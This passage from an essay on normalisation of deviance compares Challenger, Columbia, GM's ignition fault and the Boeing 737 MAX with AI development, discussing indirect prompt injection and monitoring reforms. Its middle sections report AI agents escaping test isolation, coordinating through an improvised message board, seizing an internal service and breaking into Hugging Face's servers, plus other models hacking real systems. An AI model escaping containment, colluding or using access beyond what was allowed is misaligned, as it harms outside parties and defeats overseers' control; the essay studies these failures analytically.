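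Even if the true figure was somewhat higher, Challenger was still likely to survive. Thiokol's engineers therefore could not have proved that the joint would fail, however good their analysis. And if the shuttle had come back safely, NASA could have cited a successful flight at 31°F the next time anyone worried about the cold.

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. The charts listed the damage by launch date, and Tufte redrew the data by temperature to bring out the danger, as Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* describes. Boisjoly joined a philosopher and two other co-authors to defend the engineers in a lecture, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996), and they published a longer version in 2002. Tufte's argument has two difficulties. Aerossurance considers it unclear how much of the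 data anyone had gathered in one place by that night, and the relevant temperature was that of the rings, which Thiokol had to calculate and which could differ from that of the air. Vice gives the air temperature at launch, 36°F, while the commission lists the joint at 31°F.

Tufte is right that a better graph would have helped, but it is harsh to blame people who had a few hours to prepare. NASA and Thiokol had known for a year that cold might matter. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the two accidents, they had not collected better temperature data because they regarded the damage as within their experience, trusted the backup ring and thought such cold weather unlikely to return to Florida. The analysis was missing in January 1986 largely because the problem had come to seem normal.

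### Columbia

Columbia's fault was in the foam that insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. Foam broke off during launch and struck the fragile tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. The design did not allow for such strikes, but NASA had expected other forces to damage tiles and had budgeted from the start for replacing them, so staff came to treat foam damage as part of the same maintenance job. They classed it as "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced that label after Challenger to direct more attention to unfamiliar problems, which drew attention away from familiar ones.

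In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank and hit one of the boosters. Earlier losses from the same place had been formally classified as in-flight anomalies, but managers gave this one a lower classification. They set a deadline for dealing with it, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's next flight. On that flight, in January 2003, foam struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch.

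Engineers asked three times for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit, and managers let none of them go ahead. The engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures that might have shown it, which put them in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers in 1986. Sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the wing through the hole and destroyed the shuttle.

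The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had made many changes, including creating a safety office at headquarters, but had not given it the direct authority the Rogers Commission recommended. The shuttle programme had also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the previous decade while keeping up its launch schedule. The Board found that by 2003 NASA was again too relaxed about unexpected behaviour in the shuttle, its safety staff were again not speaking up enough, and schedule pressure was again affecting decisions.

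However, the board found no series of memos expressing growing concern about foam, like those that Ray, Boisjoly and others had written about the O-rings. Normalisation seems to have gone further before Columbia, since even the specialists had apparently stopped worrying about the foam until it hit the wing.

### Did managers knowingly gamble?

On a harsher reading, managers knew that the joints were dangerous and took the risk anyway. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The commission's findings also include Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, which suggests a deliberate gamble.

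Early news reports gave Vaughan, who studied corporate misconduct, a similar suspicion that managers had broken safety rules. She worked through about 122,000 pages of NASA documents and 160 interviews conducted for the commission, and closely examined three of the most controversial decisions. To her surprise, all three followed NASA's rules. A waiver was a formal procedure with its own paperwork and signatures, but members of the commission had taken "waive" to mean that managers ignored requirements. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, she wrote, "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". The engineers' analyses and the safe flights had convinced them that the risk was acceptable.

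The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also rejected the comparison. It noted that NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, when a fault such as bad wiring clearly threatened a flight. Managers who were willing to risk lives to keep to the schedule would have been tempted to fly with those faults too.

The cost of the accident is another reason to doubt that NASA weighed the risk and chose to accept it. A White House committee later put the cost of recovering from Challenger at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. If Dalal and colleagues were right about the risks, launching in the cold instead of waiting for 60°F carried an extra expected cost of

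(0.13 − 0.02) × $12 billion ≈ $1.3 billion

before counting the seven lives. An agency that knew these odds and cared only about money would have waited for warmer weather. Individual managers might still have gained from launching on time, since they would not have paid the $12 billion. But they would also have had to believe that the risk was small, or that nobody would hold them responsible.

Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years up to 1984, when most of the specialists, including those with no stake in the schedule, thought the joint was safe enough. It is less complete for the last seven months before the launch. By then a ring had burned far beyond the predicted maximum, and Boisjoly had described in writing how the crew might die. The Rogers Commission also found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to the next level of management, as NASA's rules required,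 which conflicts with the view that managers followed every rule. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later accused some people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful in the months after the accident. That is evidence of a cover-up, but not necessarily of a knowing gamble, because people may cover up honest mistakes just as readily.

The board stressed that individuals remain responsible for their decisions, but it thought replacing them would not solve the problem, because their successors would face the same schedules, budgets and definitions of acceptable risk.

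### Evidence from other industries

Two accidents at one agency are a narrow basis for a general theory. In 2023 Nejc Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), the review found consistent evidence of it in all five industries.

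The review makes it unlikely that the process is peculiar to NASA, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the process leads to harm. Researchers tend to apply a concept where they expect it to fit, and they study organisations that have had accidents more closely than those that have not. Many workplaces probably tolerate small departures from the rules for decades without hurting anyone, and some of the rules may have been stricter than necessary. To estimate the danger, researchers would have to choose a set of tolerated deviations before knowing their outcomes, then track what happened.

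### Is it happening in AI development?

Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers are going through the same process, and name four mechanisms. Production pressure comes from competition among companies and between the United States and China. Developers take false assurance from past success, treating good test scores and uneventful launches as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. Structural secrecy separates safety researchers from the people who decide on launches. Independent oversight is weak, because developers define, carry out and enforce most of their own safety tests, and few people outside the companies have the expertise to check them.

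Vaughan found that normalisation, production pressure and structural secrecy worked together at NASA, and that none was enough alone. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that AI is worse than the earlier cases because mechanisms that appeared singly in them appear together in AI development. A better reason for concern is that AI developers often cannot tell whether an odd response is a warning or ordinary behaviour, whereas engineers could measure the damage to a burned O-ring.

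Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence the departures of safety researchers, companies' revisions to their safety policies, and the gap between how models score on tests and how they behave in use. They admit that "consistency is not proof", because the same facts would fit companies that were learning and adapting in difficult conditions. They acknowledge that AI developers discuss such dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did before their accidents, but doubt that awareness is enough when schedules and reporting lines stay the same.

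In August 2026, OpenAI published an account of an incident the month before, in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems. A single incident, however alarming, is not enough to show normalisation, which depends on how people respond when similar incidents follow. It would be a bad sign if OpenAI began to record similar escapes as a known problem within its past experience.

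Barkett and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a test of whether the companies are learning or normalising deviance. Researchers would collect every version of each company's published safety policy, classify each change as stricter or more permissive, and compare the timing of the changes with that of safety findings, incidents and competitors' moves. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and strengthen or refine the thresholds at which precautions apply. If they are normalising deviance, the wording should become more permissive over time, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and clauses that let a company relax its rules when rivals relax theirs should become entrenched.

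The idea is good, but a naive version would find normalisation everywhere. Suppose that rivals launch important models at random, once a month on average. The probability of at least one launch in the 30 days before any given date is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

so about six in ten policy revisions would follow a rival's launch even if there were no connection. Researchers would have to show that revisions follow launches more often than that. They would also need people to classify the changes without knowing the dates, or the classification might reflect what the researchers expected to find. With only a handful of revisions per company, the result could easily remain unclear.

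Some changes would also be hard to assign to either side. A rival's launch can provide safety information, for example if millions of people use a model without the harm that a policy was meant to prevent. This might justify a looser rule, or it might be the kind of false assurance that misled NASA. A company can also drift without changing its policy. NASA kept its formal backup requirement and launch constraint, but officials waived them more readily. A fuller test would examine waivers, exceptions and internal launch decisions, which outsiders rarely see.

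### Tolerated weaknesses in AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a more specific argument about AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. These agents can act on a user's behalf by running programs or sending messages. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Rehberger argues that because no model reliably resists this attack, other software should check a model's output before anything acts on it.

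He thinks companies are instead letting agents take important actions with fewer checks, because most of the time nothing goes wrong. Temporary shortcuts become the usual way of working, and teams forget why they had the safeguards. Agents have already wiped a production database and formatted hard drives by mistake, with no attacker involved. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post recommending the essay, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious and well-publicised economic harm.

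A good safety record is even less reassuring for an AI agent than it was for the shuttle, because attackers choose their targets. Cold weather did not become more likely because NASA had ignored it. But attackers have little reason to target an agent that has few users and can do little, and much more reason once it has access to millions of email accounts. A lack of attacks before the agent has that access is therefore little evidence of whether attacks will come afterwards.

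It is less certain that this is normalisation in Vaughan's sense. Rehberger points out that vendors sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers. A company that publishes such a warning evidently knows about the danger, whereas NASA's managers believed the joint was safe. The vendor may have decided that the benefits are worth the risk, or that customers will suffer most of the harm. That would be closer to a calculated gamble, and better training in how organisations drift into accepting risk would do little to change it. Rehberger's account better fits the companies that use these agents, where staff may stop checking an agent's work because it has been right so far.

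### What counts as deviance without a standard

NASA had a clear baseline, because its designers expected no damage to the O-rings. Developers of a new technology may not have one. Barkett and colleagues argue that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, so people may never notice that a practice is deviant, even if it would look reckless in an older field. The lack of an independent baseline is also a problem for their own argument, because it leaves no agreed way to settle whether a practice is deviant, as a critic might claim, or normal, as a developer might.

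Where there is no agreed standard for AI safety, a standard from a neighbouring field can sometimes be used. Rehberger's case is stronger than the general one because software engineers agreed, long before AI agents existed, that a program should not trust input from strangers. Where no other field offers a standard, a developer can be judged against its own earlier statements. This fits Vaughan's concept well, since it concerns an organisation's departure from its own expectations. Before testing a model, a company could write down which behaviours it does not expect to see and what it would do if it saw them. Outsiders could then check whether it kept to this without agreeing on how safe AI should be.

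A company should still be free to change its expectations, because early limits are partly guesswork and some will turn out too strict. But it should have learned something that justifies the change. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that NASA's engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never why. Engineers with a sound explanation should be able to predict the next result, and a failed prediction is a reason to stop. Thiokol predicted that gas could remove no more than 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring. After a ring lost 171 thousandths, NASA changed the leak test and launched the next shuttle within five weeks.

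## How warnings fail to reach the people who decide

The NASA officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had argued against it the night before and still opposed it after their managers gave way. They were also unaware of Thiokol's written advice against launching and of much of the history of the O-ring damage. *Challenger* (Lingenfelter, 2026) summarises these findings by the Rogers Commission, which thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, though that judgement benefits from hindsight.

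The dispute could have failed to reach them without anyone hiding it. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle office at Marshall, testified that he saw no clear need to tell the next level of management, because everyone responsible had dealt with the concern and agreed on the answer. An organisation could hardly function if its managers passed on every argument they had settled. But when a manager reports only the answer, a close and bitter decision looks the same as an easy one. Vaughan calls this kind of information loss structural secrecy.

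### What happens to a warning on the way up

Specialists often see only part of a problem. By 2005 engineers at General Motors knew that a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the ignition of some small cars while they were moving. They knew this would stall the engine but did not realise it would also disable the airbags, although others at the company knew how the airbags were wired. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

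The lawyer Anton Valukas, whom GM hired to investigate, found that engineers had classed the stalling as a matter of "customer convenience" because a driver could still steer. This meant that a repair had to justify its cost, whereas a safety defect would have needed an urgent repair. GM had also trained staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "problem" in documents, for fear of lawsuits, which made written warnings sound milder than their writers may have intended. Some information was lost less innocently. In 2006, one engineer approved a better switch without changing its part number, which confused colleagues who later tried to work out why only the older cars had the fault.

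A summary can also make a doubt easy to miss, even when its writers have included it. While Columbia was in orbit, Boeing engineers prepared a slide about tests in which foam had struck the shuttle's tiles. In the heading, they wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", or a margin of safety. In the last line, they gave the volume of the foam as 3 cubic inches in the tests and about 1,920 for the piece that hit Columbia. The tests were a poor guide to the damage because the real piece was 640 times larger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that the crew's lives were at risk.

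Small losses add up when a warning has to pass through several people. Suppose there are four levels of management and each passes on a warning with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

so most warnings never arrive, although every manager passes on most of the warnings they receive.

Leaders can therefore read too much into hearing nothing. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, and that staff would always report such a fault to their own manager. If no warning reaches the top, the probability should fall only to

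(0.1 × 0.59) ÷ (0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent.

A second, independent route to the top would raise the chance of a warning getting through to

1 − 0.59² ≈ 0.65

But the routes must be independent. A second route adds very little if everyone on both regards stalling as a matter of convenience. Asking to see every warning wouldn't work either, because leaders would soon miss the important ones among the trivial ones.

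### Why people keep quiet

Some warnings never reach decision-makers because employees don't voice them. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Asked why, 30 percent mentioned fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 25 percent thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5 percent feared punishment.

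The 85 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who had ever kept quiet about something they considered important, and many of the concerns were about pay or a colleague's performance. A 2012 survey by Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote of 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline is more relevant to safety. Crew members had stayed silent in about half of the situations they reported where they felt they should speak up. This is discouraging because airlines have trained crews to speak up for decades, but the situations people remember may not be a fair sample.

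A promise not to punish anyone will do little to encourage employees to speak up if they expect to be ignored. James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison reported in 2010 that more than a quarter of the people in an American survey had kept quiet about routine problems to avoid wasting their time, not because they feared the consequences. A manager could do more to encourage these people by telling them what happened to their last suggestion.

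People can also stay silent out of respect for the chain of command. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who wanted pictures of Columbia's damaged wing, drafted an email saying that the refusal to obtain them was wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it, he cited NASA's own posters urging people to speak up if something was unsafe. He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to go over his managers' heads.

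### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to see the agents' full ability. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. More than six weeks before the break-in, staff had seen signs that this isolation was failing.

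OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe what different groups of staff knew. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal service, and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to one of the hacking tests and worked out that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

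The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and later brought a rebuilt version online. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

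By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the non-profit METR carried out with Redwood Research.

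Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into. The next day OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate and start shutting the tests down. On 20 July they discovered that credentials their agents had collected had been involved in the break-in. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until about a week after the event.

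No group seems to have had all the relevant facts in early July. The team in May had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. The responders in June had seen agents using the message board during a hacking test. The responders in July knew that agents had taken over an important internal service. Someone who knew only about the takeover had good reason to see a software flaw, but someone who knew all three facts could have suspected that the agents would keep looking for ways to cooperate and get out, whichever route OpenAI closed.

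On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI responded as a security team normally would to a software flaw. It blocked the flaw, told the supplier and went back to work. This would probably have been enough if the flaw had been the main problem, but the agents had been trained while the first message board existed, and they found a replacement within about a day. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. GM's engineers had made a similar mistake when they classified a deadly fault as a nuisance.

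### Normalisation or ordinary triage?

The decision of 27 June looks like normalisation of deviance. AI developers often find their models getting high scores by unintended methods, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Staff who had dealt with many such cases might have seen the message board as one more, the kind of problem NASA would have called "in-family".

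The decision could also have been ordinary triage. Security staff receive many alerts and have to choose which to act on. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so suspicious activity is a weaker sign of danger there than it would be elsewhere. Suppose that one alert in 200 from these tests comes from a real escape, that 90 percent of real escapes look alarming, and that 10 percent of harmless events look just as alarming. The chance that an alarming alert is real is then

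(0.005 × 0.9) ÷ (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 percent. Staff who let the test run would nearly always be right.

Being right most of the time is not enough if the rare mistake does great harm. If the chance of an escape is 4.3 percent, stopping a test is worthwhile when an escape would do more than about 23 times as much harm as the pause. Pausing an internal test for a day does far less harm than breaking into another company, so a responder who reasoned this way would probably have stopped the test.

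Triage is also a weaker excuse for 27 June than it first appears, because the responders already knew that the alert was real and what the agents were doing. They only had to judge how much it mattered that agents were using an internal service in a way nobody had intended. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) describes the case as a fairly ordinary failure of security operations and points out that modern systems for running untrusted code assume that something will eventually break out. Responders who shared that assumption would not have needed a new theory of AI behaviour to take the message board seriously.

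If the responders in June had never heard about the sighting in May, they could not have grown used to it, and structural secrecy would explain more of what happened than normalisation would.

OpenAI's internal records could help distinguish ordinary triage from normalisation. If this was ordinary triage, staff would have treated equally serious alerts much the same in January and June, and would have explained in the 27 June notes why this alert posed little danger. If it was normalisation, staff would have become more lenient over the months, and would have justified continuing in the notes by citing earlier cases that ended harmlessly. Records of who knew about the May sighting would show whether anyone had passed the information on. Investigators could also mix the June alert with harmless ones and ask experienced responders from other companies which tests they would stop, without revealing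 the outcomes.

No outsider has published such an analysis. METR and Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their terms excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process. Structural secrecy is the part of the explanation best supported by the published evidence, because OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp what other staff had seen. But that account comes from the company under scrutiny, and it is more comfortable for the leaders than a finding that they knew.

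### Warnings that did arrive

Some of OpenAI's senior leaders had heard a more general warning. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

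Structural secrecy cannot explain that exchange, because the email reached people with the power to act, and they put the schedule first. But the warning was about poor monitoring, and the executives may not have imagined anything like the events of July. The email would have been much harder to dismiss if it had also described what the team saw in late May.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The staff mainly feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology, so this was not an early warning about escaping agents. The experience may still have taught some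 employees that raising security concerns was a waste of time.

OpenAI disputes the general picture. Its spokesman said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has dedicated channels for raising concerns and knows that it must improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. Such channels are useful, but the two employees already had a way to reach senior management, so a better measure would be how often a concern has changed a decision.

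Speaking up may also have come to seem riskier. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their claim that the firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak" up. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact, and he said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the firings to METR or the break-in.

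Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its specific reasons. Colleagues who can't tell either may decide it is safer to say nothing, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals. Confidentiality makes this hard to avoid, but OpenAI could let someone both sides trust examine the evidence and report whether the dismissals were justified.

### A rule for uncertain alerts

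OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. Automated monitors now examine the written reasoning of more of its models, and the most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced in 1986, because the test stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue.

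The rule would have helped on 27 June only if someone had classed the alert as serious. The responders thought the alert was real but did not require a halt. OpenAI is therefore also listing the kinds of behaviour that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised cooperation between agents. This is probably the more important change, because whoever is on call will no longer decide what counts as serious.

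OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, because the company had used lessons from the investigation to improve its detection of these particular kinds of behaviour. Testing the monitoring on behaviour that nobody has seen before would be fairer.

### Similar incidents at other companies

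*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Google later disclosed similar incidents, and 杨 reports that all three companies were unaware of the attacks while they were happening.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found in its assessment that the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. The organisational failure seems to have differed from OpenAI's, because Anthropic's staff wrongly believed that the tests were offline, whereas some of OpenAI's staff had already seen agents getting out. An automatic check of the connection before each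 test could have caught Anthropic's mistake, but it would not have got OpenAI's warning to the people who decide.

According to the New York Times report that 杨 summarises, OpenAI has had more incidents of worrying AI behaviour than its rivals, with over ten in all. The count is hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder or reports more openly will have a longer list. The time each company took to notice and respond would be more informative, but Sabin gives no such figures for Anthropic or Meta, and a fair ranking would also need Google's.

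A useful comparison would separate how long the behaviour went unseen from how long it then took someone to stop it. At OpenAI, the agents posted their first message on 12 May, and staff noticed the message board about two weeks later. The tests then ran for nearly eight more weeks, with a short interruption after the outage, before the company began shutting them down on 19 July. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, but most of the delay came after someone at OpenAI had seen the problem.

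## Schedule pressure and delegated oversight: the Boeing 737 MAX

OpenAI's executives were responding to a warning when they said that tests had to move quickly. Pressure to save time and money can also cause harm before anyone sees a problem to warn about, by biasing many ordinary decisions slightly in the same direction. The best-documented recent case is Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people.

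### Moving towards a boundary nobody can see

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's work as moving around a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to push the work towards accidents. Safety campaigns counteract them, but only while somebody keeps the campaigns going.

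People notice cost and effort every day, but they rarely know how close they are to an accident. Backup protections make this harder to judge, because when one of several defences stops working, nothing visible happens, and the defences can decay unnoticed. Rasmussen found this kind of problem in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People responsible for loading, passenger numbers, timetables and docking had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their choices combined.

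He compared everyday variation in work to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules. A simple calculation shows why a slight bias in such variation is hard to notice. Suppose each decision moves the work one step, with a 55 percent chance of moving towards the boundary and a 45 percent chance of moving away. After four decisions, the average movement towards the boundary is

4 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.4 steps

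while chance alone typically moves the work about √4 = 2 steps in either direction. After 400 decisions, the average movement is 40 steps and the random part only about 20. The bias is now fairly clear, although no single decision was unusual. These numbers are invented, and Rasmussen's model gives no way to calculate how far away the boundary is.

In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker described how this happens over time. As with the O-ring damage, each step looks small and reasonable beside the last and makes the next easier to justify. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000, killing 88 people, after a badly greased screw in the tail wore out. The airline had more than tripled the time between greasings in several steps over about a decade.

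NASA's engineers explained away warnings, but an organisation can also drift while following its rules and seeing nothing odd.

### A new aircraft for existing pilots

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's best-selling airliner. Boeing could either design a new aircraft or fit bigger engines to the 737, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper, and airlines could use their existing 737 pilots.

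The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. A main goal of the programme was for pilots of the previous 737 to need no simulator training for the MAX. In May 2013 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told senior colleagues that the training had to take 16 hours or less and be at a level pilots could complete on a computer.

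This goal was legitimate, since airlines save money when pilots can switch easily between aircraft, and familiar controls can prevent mistakes. But it gave Boeing a reason to reject changes that might have made the MAX safer. In 2013 an engineer proposed a backup airspeed indicator that was already in use on Boeing's 787. Managers turned it down because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from the requirement for a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first.

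Senior managers kept a clock counting down the schedule in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator". In June 2018 a factory supervisor, Ed Pierson, wrote to the 737's general manager that production pressure was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He testified that when he suggested a pause, as the military would have ordered, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson's warning is good evidence of pressure in the factory, but the fault behind the crashes was in the design, which Boeing had settled before he wrote.

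### How MCAS grew

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS originally worked only at high speed. It needed both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, or

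2.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.2

times as far. The new version no longer needed a high g-force, so a false reading of the angle of attack was enough to set it off. The MAX had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

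Boeing's engineers asked about possible failures while MCAS was being developed. In December 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. In June 2016 an adviser asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That month, MCAS repeatedly worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which happened in both crashes.

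Dekker's account only partly fits this case. Boeing quadrupled MCAS's authority at a single meeting, which was a large step. It probably seemed small because the engineers were updating a function they had already assessed, and their earlier reasons for thinking it safe seemed to still apply.

### The four-second assumption

Aircraft makers grade each possible failure by how much harm it would do, and only the worst grades call for backups such as a second sensor. Boeing gave a false activation of MCAS a lower grade because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. US guidance was to assume that they would respond within four seconds.

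In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react, and he found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing cited this in several versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018 but never told the FAA, because no rule required it to. The same document put the typical reaction time at about four seconds.

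One slow response does not prove that the four-second figure was wrong for most pilots. But the risk depends on the slowest crews. Suppose that 5 percent of crews would react too late. Regulators generally want a catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, so a false activation would have to happen less often than

10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁸

per flight hour, or once in 50 million hours. A single sensor on the outside of an aircraft's nose is unlikely to be that reliable. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

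A false reading also set off several other alarms, so real crews faced a more confusing problem than a stabiliser moving by itself. Most of them had never heard of MCAS. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

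Another defence, an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft, and pilots had not noticed. This resembles the decay that Rasmussen described, except that Boeing found out about the fault and kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because it has too few specialists to check everything, and the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its maker. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing paid the employees who did the work, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

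At first the FAA kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It handed one over to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because the draft needed corrections, and at the same time delegated final approval of that analysis to Boeing. The FAA certified the MAX that March.

The FAA also had an incomplete picture of MCAS. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and an employee representing the FAA agreed. Boeing points out that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff observed the stronger version during test flights. But an international panel of regulators found that the information reached separate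 FAA groups in fragments, and that Boeing did not update its certification plans to cover the change at low speed. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a special review, which would probably have exposed the danger.

Delegation did put knowledgeable people where they could spot problems. The engineer who asked about a single faulty sensor in 2015 was one of the FAA's representatives. But he raised his concerns only within Boeing, so the FAA got little benefit from having him there.

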